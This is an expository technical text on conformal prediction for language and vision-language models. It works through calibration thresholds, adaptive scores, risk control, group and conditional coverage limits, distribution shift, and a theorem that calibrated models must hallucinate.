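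### An example with nine calibration questions

Take the score to be one minus the model's probability for the option, $1-p$, and the risk level to be 0.2. Suppose the right answers to nine calibration questions have these scores:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.95

The rank is $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. Every option with a probability of at least 0.30 stays in the set.

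A new question has four options, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.02. Their scores are 0.38, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.98, so the set contains the first two.

The same nine scores give other sets at other risk levels.

| Risk level α | Rank k | Threshold | Lowest probability kept | Options kept for the new question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | none |
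| 0.4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62, 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 10 | infinite | 0 | all four |

One can also work out for each option the risk level at which it drops out. This is its conformal p-value, the share of the $n+1$ scores that are at least as large as the option's own, counting itself:

$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \geq s(X_{n+1}, y)\}}{n+1}.$$

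The four options have p-values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an option stays in the set when its p-value is above α. A p-value of 0.1 means that the option fits its question worse than all nine right answers fitted theirs. The four p-values add up to 1.1, so they are not the probabilities that each option is right.

A wrong option with probability 0.97, like the peaches in the earlier example, is again alone in the set at a risk level of 0.2, and also at 0.1, because the other three options share the remaining 0.03 and so each score at least 0.97. At 0.05 the set contains all four options, but only because nine calibration questions are too few for that risk level. With a larger calibration set, the prediction set could include the right answer only if enough calibration questions had right answers with probabilities as low as this one's.

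The score $1-p$ also behaves strangely at the other extreme, when the model is almost as uncertain as it can be. If the four probabilities are 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20, none reaches 0.30, so the set is empty and the user gets no candidates.

### What a bad score costs

The proof doesn't depend on the score being $1-p$. It would still work if the developer ignored the image and question and gave each option a separate random score between 0 and 1, because those scores are exchangeable too. At a risk level of 0.1, the threshold would be near 0.90, so each option, right or wrong, would have about a 90% chance of scoring below it and entering the set. With four options, the set would contain about 3.6 on average.

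The guarantee would also hold for a model that never received the image, as long as the calibration questions came without images as well. Models kept much of their benchmark accuracy without images in the tests by Asadi and colleagues, so such sets might even be fairly small. Coverage close to 90% on a benchmark is therefore a check on the code and the data split, not evidence that the model is accurate or uses the image. Learning anything about the model also requires looking at the size of the sets, and learning whether it uses the image requires comparing them with sets made without it.

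Choosing a score is therefore most of the practical work. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, $1-p$ gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover easy groups of questions too often and hard groups too rarely. The main alternative is the score behind adaptive prediction sets (APS), from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. It sorts the options from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities until it reaches the candidate:

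$$s(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r(y)} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(1)} \geq p_{(2)} \geq \dots$ are the sorted probabilities and $r(y)$ is the candidate's position. The idea is that if the model's probabilities were exactly right, one could add options until their total reached 90%, and the set would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on every single question. Real probabilities are not exact, so a calibrated threshold takes the place of the 90%.

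Suppose the model ranked the right answer first in all but the two hardest of the nine calibration questions. In one of those, the right answer came second with probability 0.30, behind an option with 0.66. In the other, it came second with 0.05, behind an option with 0.93. The nine adaptive scores, sorted, are 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98, and the threshold at a risk level of 0.2 is 0.96. The usual rule keeps options in order of probability, up to and including the first one whose running total reaches the threshold, so the set is never empty. Including that option can only enlarge the set, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

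| Probabilities of the four options | Options kept with 1 − p, threshold 0.70 | Options kept with the adaptive score, threshold 0.96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.62, 0.31, 0.05, 0.02 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.29, 0.27, 0.24, 0.20 | 0 | 4 |

The adaptive sets grow as the model becomes less certain, as most people would expect. They also tend to be larger than the sets from the other score. One reason is that, among the nine scores, a right answer with a probability of 0.95 has a worse score than one with 0.45. A common remedy is to subtract a random fraction of the candidate's own probability from its score. Romano and colleagues report that adaptive sets had better coverage within groups than the alternatives they compared, though the theorem still guarantees only average coverage over all questions. Neither score helps if the option at 0.97 in the first row of the table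 is wrong.

### How much coverage depends on the calibration sample

The 80% in the nine-score example is an average over all the sets of nine questions the developer might have drawn. The developer draws only one set and keeps its threshold. The coverage of that threshold on future questions is a fixed number, which could be well below 80%.

If the questions are independent draws from one source and the scores have no ties, the distribution of this number is known exactly. Replace each calibration score with the share of future right answers that will score at or below it. These shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The coverage of the threshold is then the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

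$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to a 2012 paper by Vovk. The result requires more than exchangeability, which is enough for the average.

With nine calibration questions and a risk level of 0.2, coverage follows Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.12. About one calibration sample in five gives true coverage below 70%. With 99 questions and a risk level of 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Even then, 46% of calibration samples give coverage below 90%.

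When $(n+1)\alpha$ is a whole number, the variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so the developer has to collect about four times as many questions to halve the standard deviation. For a risk level of 0.1:

| Calibration questions | Standard deviation of coverage | Two standard deviations either side of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 0.030 | 84% to 96% |
| 399 | 0.015 | 87% to 93% |
| 999 | 0.009 | 88% to 92% |
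| 9,999 | 0.003 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 questions for most purposes. That is reasonable for a risk level of 0.1, but less so for very small ones. At a risk level of 0.01 with 999 questions, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.003, so it could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

A developer who cannot collect more questions can choose a higher threshold. With 99 questions, the chance that true coverage is below 90% is 46% if the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and 6% if it is the 94th. The higher threshold also makes the sets larger and raises average coverage to 94%.

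The same variation in the threshold affects experiments. On a single split of the data, the measured error rate can land above α even when the guarantee holds, because the threshold varies and the test set is finite. The rate can also land below α when the data violate the assumptions, so a low rate does not confirm the guarantee, although Ye and Wei treat it as confirmation. Averaging over many random splits, as they do with 100, removes most of the random variation. It cannot reveal violated assumptions, because shuffling questions from one benchmark makes them exchangeable by construction.

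### Controlling losses other than a miss

Some questions have several right answers. Suppose a system is asked to name the fruit in a bowl of apples, pears and plums, and it lists only apples and pears. It has missed a third of the answer. A developer may want to limit the average share missed instead of counting every incomplete list as a failure.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to such cases. Let $\lambda$ be a setting for which larger values give larger sets, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on question $i$, here the share of fruits missed. The loss must never exceed some maximum $B$ and must never rise as $\lambda$ grows. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration questions, the developer chooses

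$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \alpha\right\},$$

and the expected loss on the new question is then at most α. The term $B/(n+1)$ treats the new question as if it would have the worst possible loss. With a maximum loss of 1, a risk level of 0.1 and 1,000 questions, the average calibration loss has to be at most 0.0991 instead of 0.1.

Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In the nine-score example, the rule requires an average calibration loss of at most 1/9, so it allows one miss. The smallest threshold with only one score above it is 0.70, as before.

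The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with a hypothetical setting $\lambda^*$, the smallest at which the average loss over all $n+1$ questions, including the new one, is at most α. Because $\hat\lambda$ is calculated with the new question's loss set to its maximum, it is at least as large as $\lambda^*$, so the new loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no greater than at $\lambda^*$. Since the order of the questions does not affect $\lambda^*$, exchangeability implies that the expected new loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the expected average loss over all $n+1$ questions, which is at most α.

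The proof has to go through $\lambda^*$. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) omits this step and applies exchangeability directly to the losses at $\hat\lambda$. But $\hat\lambda$ depends on the calibration questions and not on the new one, so the new question is no longer interchangeable with them. In the nine-score example, the threshold covers eight of the nine calibration questions (89%) but covers a new one only 80% of the time. The paper's theorem is still correct, because the proof through $\lambda^*$ covers it.

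A limit on average loss differs from a limit on how often the system misses anything. If the average share of missed fruits is 10%, the system might miss a tenth of the fruits in every bowl, or all the fruits in one bowl out of ten and none in the rest.

The requirement that the loss never rises excludes some losses that matter for hallucination. Suppose a model describes an image in five claims, four of them right, and is most confident in the wrong one. A filter that removes the least confident claims first will remove the four right ones before the wrong one, so the share of wrong claims among those that remain climbs from 20% to 100%. It drops to zero only when the filter removes the last claim too. For losses that can rise, *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the rule can fail, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

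One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one:

$$\tilde L_i(\lambda) = \sup_{t \geq \lambda} L_i(t).$$

This new loss never rises, so the guarantee holds again. But in the example it equals 100% until the filter has removed all five claims, so it is useful only when the original loss rarely rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a milder fix that smooths out rises in the average loss instead of in each question's loss. The milder version produces a lower risk curve, but it compares that curve with α without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead examines why the proof works. A loss that never rises makes the choice of setting stable, which means roughly that leaving out the new question does not lead to a worse choice, and this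 stability controls the risk. Other procedures could then get a guarantee if one can show that they are stable in some other way.

*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the requirement by running a hypothesis test on each candidate setting. The developer computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the setting's true average loss is above α, and keeps the setting if the p-value is low enough to reject that hypothesis, after correcting for testing several settings at once. For independent losses between 0 and 1, one valid p-value is $e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat R)^2}$ when the measured loss $\hat R$ is below α. With 1,000 questions and α = 0.1, a measured loss of 0.06 gives a p-value of 0.04, so the setting passes at the 5% level if it is the only one tested. If the developer tests ten settings and divides the 5% equally among them, a setting needs a measured loss of about 0.048 or lower to pass.

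This guarantee is stronger because, with 95% probability over the calibration sample, the developer's chosen setting has a true average loss of at most α. Conformal risk control, like split conformal prediction, only limits the average over calibration samples. Papers do not always distinguish the two guarantees. Li, Hu and colleagues describe their procedure as "learn-then-test" but use the formula from conformal risk control, so the developer gets only the average guarantee.

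## What the proofs leave unprotected: groups, single questions and changed data

At a risk level of 0.1, prediction sets may miss the right answer to one question in ten, and the guarantee does not determine which questions those are. With the score $1-p$, a set misses the right answer whenever the model gives a wrong answer a probability above the score threshold. Misses can also be concentrated in one kind of image, and they can become more common if the questions change after calibration.

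### Confident hallucinations use up the allowed misses

In the earlier example, "peaches" had a probability of 0.97, which left too little for the set to include "apples". With the score $1-p$, the same happens at any threshold $\hat q$ when a wrong answer has a probability above $\hat q$, because the right answer then has a probability below $1-\hat q$ and is left out of the set. Coverage on these questions is zero, regardless of the average coverage over all questions.

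This also limits how common such questions can be. On average, the sets miss the right answer on at most 10% of questions, so at most 10% of questions can have a wrong answer with a probability above the threshold. If the model is confidently wrong more often, calibration raises the threshold and the sets grow. For example, if wrong answers have a probability of at least 0.97 on 15% of questions, the threshold will normally be at least 0.97. The sets then miss the questions where the model gave the right answer the lowest probability.

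The reverse doesn't always hold, because a miss need not be a confident hallucination. On a yes-or-no question, the only wrong answer gets all the probability that the right one lacks, so in every miss the wrong answer has a probability above the threshold. With four options and a threshold of 0.90, the three wrong answers share more than 0.90 in a miss, but the most probable of them could have little more than 0.30. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20 and a threshold of 0.70, the miss was due entirely to the model's uncertainty.

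How concentrated the misses are also depends on the score. Random scores would spread them evenly over all questions. The adaptive score, which adds up probabilities from the top, misses the right answer only when the options ranked above it already reach the threshold. This removes the misses caused by evenly spread probabilities and leaves those where the model put nearly all the probability on one or a few wrong options. Some "confident hallucinations" are errors in the answer key. More than half of the answers that one study had counted as wrong under the original POPE labels turned out to be right.

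A direct test of the argument would record the probability of the model's top answer on every missed question. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) come close to such a test, finding that a single threshold misses hard prompts far more often than easy ones. Their results do not settle the argument, however, because their score comes from a verifier, a model that rates each candidate answer separately. The ratings do not have to add up to 1, so a right answer can get a poor rating without any wrong answer getting a good one. In their tests on images and mathematics, "hard" means that the verifier rated the candidates poorly on average, so many of the misses on hard prompts are probably cases of doubt.

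### How 90% on average can hide 33%

Suppose 95% of a system's questions concern daytime photographs and 5% concern night photographs. Its prediction sets contain the right answer for 93% of the daytime questions but only 33% of the night ones. Out of 10,000 questions, that makes 8,835 of 9,500 by day and 165 of 500 by night, or 9,000 in total. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, so a developer who checks only that figure will miss the low coverage at night.

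If a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the questions, its miss rate can be as high as $\alpha/\pi$, up to a maximum of 100%. At a risk level of $\alpha = 0.1$, a group that makes up half of the questions could have a miss rate of 20%, one that makes up a fifth could have 50%, and any group of a tenth or less could have no coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

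Smaller gaps of this kind also appear in ordinary data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, built prediction sets for a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a risk level of 0.05. Over eight runs, the miss rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. It was also 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many. Spam was harder for the filter to recognise, so using a single threshold for all messages led to more misses for spam.

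### Why no method can guarantee 90% for each question

The obvious wish is for 90% coverage on every question, not just on average. In symbols, for every possible distribution of the data and almost every question $x$,

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\bigr) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

For the question about the bowl of apples, the right answer is fixed, so once the developer has chosen a threshold, the prediction set either contains "apples" or it doesn't. Only the calibration sample can vary. Coverage of 90% on this one question would therefore mean that 90% of the samples the developer might have drawn lead to a set containing "apples". With 999 calibration questions, the threshold moves very little from sample to sample, so for most questions this share is close to 0 or 100%.

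In 2012, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee the inequality above, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) traces the result to a 2005 book by Vovk and others. The theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from one source, that the guarantee must hold for every possible source, and that the exact question $x$ has probability zero of coming up again. For numerical answers, the prediction interval must then be infinitely long at almost every such question (in Vovk's version, with probability at least $1-\alpha$). When the answer comes from a list of options, the set must include each option, right or wrong, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With four options and a risk level of 0.1, the set contains at least 3.6 options on average, the same as with random scores.

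The proof compares two worlds that differ only in a small region of images around the new one, where the right answer in the second world is always "plums". If the region holds one question in a million, 1,000 calibration questions have about a 0.1% chance of including any from it. The calibration data therefore look the same in both worlds about 99.9% of the time, so the method must include plums almost as often in the first world as in the second. In the second world it must include them at least 90% of the time, because its guarantee is 90% coverage everywhere. It must therefore include plums almost 90% of the time in the first world too, even though the bowl there holds apples. The same argument applies to peaches and pears, and shrinking the region closes the remaining gap to 90%.

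The bound can't be improved, because a method can get exactly 90% coverage on every question by listing all the options 90% of the time, at random, and none the rest of the time. Its sets give the user no information about which answer is correct.

There are only finitely many digital images, so each one has some positive probability. Vovk points out that if one exact question keeps coming up, a developer can calibrate on past cases of that question alone. This makes little practical difference, because almost no photograph appears twice. The theorem's more important limit is that it only covers guarantees made without assumptions. If similar images tend to have similar answers, a method can get close to 90% on single questions as the data grow, and Lei and Wasserman construct one that does so for numerical answers. The developer then has to trust that assumption, which the calibration data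 cannot fully check.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the questions. One simple way is to lower the risk level for all questions from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses then fall in one group of share $\delta$, the miss rate there is at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. For groups of 5% and $\alpha = 0.1$, this requires overall coverage of 99.5% and therefore very large sets. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better when answers are numerical and inputs never repeat.

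For questions with one right answer and a fixed threshold, we can see why by forming a group from all the questions that the sets miss, plus enough others to bring its share up to $\delta$. If the overall miss rate is $m$, the miss rate in this group is $m/\delta$, which is at most $\alpha$ only if $m \leq \alpha\delta$. A guarantee for every group must cover groups that nobody would think to name, such as the questions that this model gets confidently wrong.

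The promise becomes feasible again if the developer restricts the kinds of groups. How feasible it is depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of groups, which is the largest number of points that groups in the class can divide up in every possible way. One such class contains every group of the form "images within some distance of a given image", with distance measured pixel by pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the VC dimension of this class is 150,529. According to a theorem by Barber and colleagues, which concerns numerical answers and a slightly stricter form of the guarantee, the promise is infeasible for such a class unless the number of labelled questions $n$ exceeds about half the VC dimension, here about 75,000.

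For prediction sets to be nearly as small as possible, the VC dimension should be well below $\delta n/(\log n)^2$, up to a constant. With $\delta = 0.05$, this quantity is about 1 for 1,000 questions and 38 for 100,000. It is therefore realistic to define groups by a few features, such as time of day or type of scan, but not by raw pixels.

### A separate threshold for each group

When the groups are few and known in advance, the developer can sort the calibration questions by group and compute a separate threshold from each group's scores. This is often called Mondrian conformal prediction. The usual proof applies within each group, so each gets at least 90% coverage. Lei and Wasserman's "local validity" applies the same idea to small cells of the input space.

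In Vovk's spam example, separate thresholds for email and spam brought the miss rates to 5.10% and 5.15%. The share of messages with both labels in the set rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. The groups in this example are the correct labels, which are unknown when a message arrives, but the method still works because it tests each candidate label against that label's threshold. On questions like "Is there a chair in the image?", this would give separate guarantees for present and absent objects, which is useful if the model tends to say yes.

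Other groups can have their own thresholds only if the system can tell which group a new question belongs to. This is possible for night photographs, but not for questions the system will answer confidently and wrongly, because it cannot identify them in advance.

Splitting the calibration set also leaves fewer questions for setting each threshold. With 1,000 calibration questions, a group that makes up 5% of them has about 50. At a risk level of 0.1, the group's threshold is then the 46th smallest score, and its true coverage follows a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 when all 1,000 questions are used. Coverage in that group could easily be 83% or 97%. Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 cases. Reaching 100 here would require 2,000 calibration questions, and a rare disease would require far more. Combining attributes also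 increases the number of groups quickly, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, more than the number of calibration questions.

The sets also have to grow where the model performs poorly. If the right answer has a probability below 0.01 on more than a tenth of night questions, the night threshold rises above 0.99, and the sets keep every option the model gives at least 1%. The guarantee for night photographs holds again, but the sets rule out almost nothing. Daytime sets become a little smaller, because they no longer need 93% coverage to make up for lower coverage at night.

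### Thresholds that vary with the question

A photograph can be taken at night, show a crowd and come from an old phone, all at once. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues give each question the highest threshold of any group it belongs to. This is valid but cautious. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, fit a single threshold that depends on features of the question. The developer chooses a list of features $\Phi(x)$, and the method guarantees

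$$\frac{E\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}\bigr]}{E[f(X)]} \geq 1-\alpha$$

for every weighting $f$ that is never negative and that one can write as a weighted sum of the features. If $f$ is 1 for night photographs and 0 for the rest, the left side is coverage at night. If $f$ is always 1, it is ordinary marginal coverage. If $f$ is the brightness of the image, it is an average in which bright images count for more. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes conditions of this type as a partial way around the impossibility result. Demanding the condition for all possible weightings would bring back coverage at every single question, and with it the impossibility.

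The threshold is a weighted sum of the features, $\Phi(x)^\top\beta$, and the method finds the weights $\beta$ by quantile regression. At a risk level of 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 per unit when the threshold is below a right answer's score and 0.1 per unit when it is above. About 90% of the scores fall below the best fit, which is a single value if the only feature is a constant and a surface if there are more features. The regression is fitted to the calibration questions and the new question together, using the candidate answer's score for the new question.

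The proof depends on including the new question in the fit. At the best fit, no small change to the weights $\beta$ reduces the total penalty. Applying this to a change in the direction of $f$ shows that the covered questions account for at least 90% of the total $f$-weight among all $n+1$ questions. Exchangeability makes each of these questions equally likely to be the new one, so the same 90% applies to the new question on average. However, each extra feature lets the fit follow the new question's own score more closely, which makes it easier for a wrong candidate to pass the test.

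Ye, Pan and Li applied this to generated answers. Their method, conditional factuality control (CFC), works as follows:

1. Draw several candidate answers from the model and have a verifier rate each one, with lower ratings for better answers.
2. For each calibration prompt, record the best rating among the right candidates.
3. Fit a threshold for this rating that depends on features of the prompt. For mathematics and images, the features are 1, $T$ and $T^2$, where $T$ is the average rating of the candidates.
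4. For a new prompt, keep every candidate whose rating is at or below that prompt's threshold.

The threshold is more lenient for harder prompts. The theorem guarantees that the set includes at least one right answer with probability $1-\alpha$, under any weighting built from the features. Ye and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) with Llama-3-8B, and on image captions (Flickr8k) with Qwen2-VL-7B. They split the synthetic data into ten difficulty groups, the mathematics and caption data into five each, and the trivia data into two, then measured the lowest coverage in any group for each dataset.

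| Data and target | Method | Overall coverage | Worst group | Answers per set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, 90% | One threshold | 90.2% | 57.4% | 16.71 |
| | CFC | 90.3% | 88.7% | 15.53 |
| GSM8K, 95% | Fixed number of answers | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| | One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| | CFC | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| TriviaQA, 80% | Fixed number of answers | 81.6% | 69.7% | 1.75 |
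| | One threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
| | CFC | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |
| | CFC, full set with margin | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 |
| Flickr8k, 97% | Fixed number of answers | 96.4% | 93.2% | 1.00 |
| | One threshold | 95.6% | 85.2% | 1.84 |
| | CFC | 95.8% | 93.2% | 0.99 |
| | CFC, full set with margin | 97.3% | 95.2% | 1.42 |

On the synthetic data, coverage is 90% overall but 57% in the worst group, and CFC nearly closes that gap. CFC also does better than a single threshold on real data, but the cruder method of keeping only the top answer sometimes does about as well. For mathematics problems, the top answer alone gave 86.5% coverage in the worst group, only two points less than CFC, which kept an average of 2.35 answers. On captions, it matched CFC's worst-group coverage exactly, though the version of CFC with full sets and a safety margin raised that coverage from 93.2% to 95.2%, with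 an average of 1.42 captions per image. In the caption test, a single threshold covered 95.6% against a target of 97%. Average coverage over many random splits should not fall short like this, so there may have been few splits, or the calibration images may have been slightly easier than the test images.

The row labelled "CFC" also differs from the method in the theorem. For these results on real data, Ye and colleagues dropped every candidate the model produced after the best accepted one. The theorem applies to the full set, and the trimmed set's coverage on TriviaQA was 76.2%, below the 80% target.

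The theorem also does not guarantee coverage within the five difficulty groups of the mathematics and caption tests. Singling out a group means giving its examples a weight of 1 and all others 0, and no combination of 1, $T$ and $T^2$ produces those weights. The guarantee applies to smooth weightings, such as one that grows with $T^2$, so coverage of 88.5% in the worst group does not contradict it, even though the target was 95%. For TriviaQA, the features do define the two groups, but Ye and colleagues computed those features from the calibration set, whereas the theorem assumes they were fixed beforehand. They also report the best settings they found, which may make the results look better than they would be on new data.

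The safety margin comes from a second theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample, where $\delta$ is now the allowed chance of failure, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. The paper calls this "PAC conditional coverage", but the guarantee is conditional only on the calibration sample. It still averages over all prompts, so it doesn't ensure coverage for any particular group. In the synthetic experiments, $\delta$ was 0.90, so the theorem guaranteed the target coverage with a probability of only 10%.

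### When the questions change after calibration

All these guarantees assume that calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable. If the mix of questions changes, coverage can fall even though the model stays the same. In the day-and-night example, coverage is 93% by day and 33% by night. If the share of questions about night photographs rises from 5% to 50%, overall coverage drops to $0.5 \times 0.93 + 0.5 \times 0.33 = 63\%$.

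A developer who knows the new mix can correct for this kind of change exactly. Each daytime calibration question gets a weight of $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$, each night question gets a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. In general, the weight is the question's new probability divided by its old one. The inequality of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès gives the same protection even if the developer doesn't know the mix, as long as this ratio is one of the weightings $f$ in the class. Separate thresholds for day and night would also work for any mix of the two.

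But all of these remedies assume that night photographs after deployment are like those in the calibration set. If users start to send X-rays and the calibration set has none, the ratio is infinite and no weighting helps. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can ensure coverage on arbitrary new data. It bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between old and new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.2, coverage with a 90% target could fall to 70%. But one can't realistically estimate this distance without knowing both distributions.

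Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani derived a more flexible bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The developer gives each calibration question a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for questions that seem more like the new one. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022), which applies the method to data on networks, stresses that these weights must be fixed numbers, so the developer cannot tune them on the scores. The loss of coverage is then at most

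$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{\text{TV}}\bigl(R(Z), R(Z^i)\bigr), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + 1}.$$

Here $R(Z)$ is the list of all $n+1$ scores, $R(Z^i)$ is the same list with the new question and calibration question $i$ swapped, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between their distributions. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so the loss is zero.

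Suppose the calibration set has 900 daytime and 100 night questions, and the new question is from the night. Suppose also that swapping the new question with a daytime one changes the distribution of the scores by 0.2, while swapping it with a night one doesn't change it. With equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is $(900/1001) \times 0.2$, or 18 percentage points. If the daytime questions get a weight of 0.1 and the night ones a weight of 1, the bound falls to $(90/191) \times 0.2$, or 9 points, but the threshold then varies roughly as much as one computed from 330 equally weighted questions.

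Total variation distance can also overstate how much coverage will change. Suppose the developer calibrates with the share of 36 sampled answers as the probability, and later draws only 35 to save money. The old shares are multiples of 1/36 and the new ones multiples of 1/35, so they can match only at 0 and 1. The total variation distance may then be close to its maximum of 1, although coverage should barely change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the share of scores at or below each value. That is enough because coverage is the share of right answers with scores at or below the threshold. The new bounds are generally tighter, and in one of the paper's examples they allow a 90% guarantee where the older bound allows none.

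Even so, estimating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance requires the scores of the correct answers to new questions, so those questions must be labelled. A developer with 100 labelled night photographs could use them to calibrate a night threshold directly. The bounds are more useful for reasoning about how much a given change could matter than for certifying a system on new, unlabelled questions.

*SConU* (2025), short for selective conformal uncertainty, screens out unfamiliar questions by excluding test questions on which the model's uncertainty is far outside the range found in the calibration set. For example, a system calibrated on photographs might decline to answer a question about an X-ray if its sampled answers disagree much more than they did on any of the photographs. This avoids some of the worst cases, but the filter depends on the model's uncertainty. If the model names the same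 wrong disease every time, its uncertainty is as low as for an easy photograph, and the filter lets the question through.

Screening also changes which questions the coverage figure describes. Suppose coverage is 90% on all questions and the filter excludes 5% of them, all with large sets that contained the right answer. Coverage on the rest is $85/95$, or 89.5%. This loss is small, but a stricter filter would make it larger. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to apply the same fixed filter to the calibration questions and compute the threshold from the ones that pass.

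### Calibrated confidence and facts seen only once

Calibrating the model's confidence may not prevent the confident hallucinations that the sets miss, because calibration also holds only on average. Among 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 97%, a well-calibrated model gets 30 wrong, and all 30 could be among 100 answers about night photographs. The model would then be right on only 70% of those 100 answers, despite its stated confidence of 97%.

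*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a stronger result for text. Its model generates documents without a prompt, each containing at most one "factoid", an arbitrary statement that no rule can settle, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The training documents contain no errors. Calibration here means that, among statements the model generates with probability $z$, the average probability in real text is also $z$. This is a different property from confidence calibration.

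The proof starts from the facts that the training data lack. Some share of future documents will contain a fact that appeared nowhere in the $n$ training documents. One can estimate this share, the missing mass, by counting the facts that appeared exactly once and dividing by $n$. The reason is that a fact seen once could easily have been missed, so many such facts suggest many more that the sample did miss. This is the Good–Turing estimate, here $\widehat{MF}$. A calibrated model must give roughly this much probability to statements it has never seen, because real text does. But the model has no way to tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the new statements it generates will therefore be false. With probability at least 99% over the training data,

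$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose there are a million training documents, 200,000 of which contain a fact that appears nowhere else, and a million false statements for every fact. The estimate is 0.2 and the last two terms come to 0.0073, so a perfectly calibrated model would invent a fact in at least 19% of the documents it generates.

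The bound depends on the facts being both arbitrary and rare. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because rules determine the answers. They also see none for it to invent references to published articles, because most real references appear many times in the training data. The formula also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about frequency, the error term grows with the number of training documents, and the bound becomes uninformative once there are enough documents relative to unseen statements.

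In Kalai and Vempala's model, a document without a fact counts as true, so a system that abstains by writing "I don't know" instead of an unseen statement never hallucinates. But it is miscalibrated, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than real documents do. In the example, its miscalibration must be at least 0.19 by the inequality. The theorem thus describes a trade-off between inventing facts and matching the statistics of text, and Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that it does not make hallucination inevitable. Training after the initial stage can reduce hallucination by giving up some calibration.

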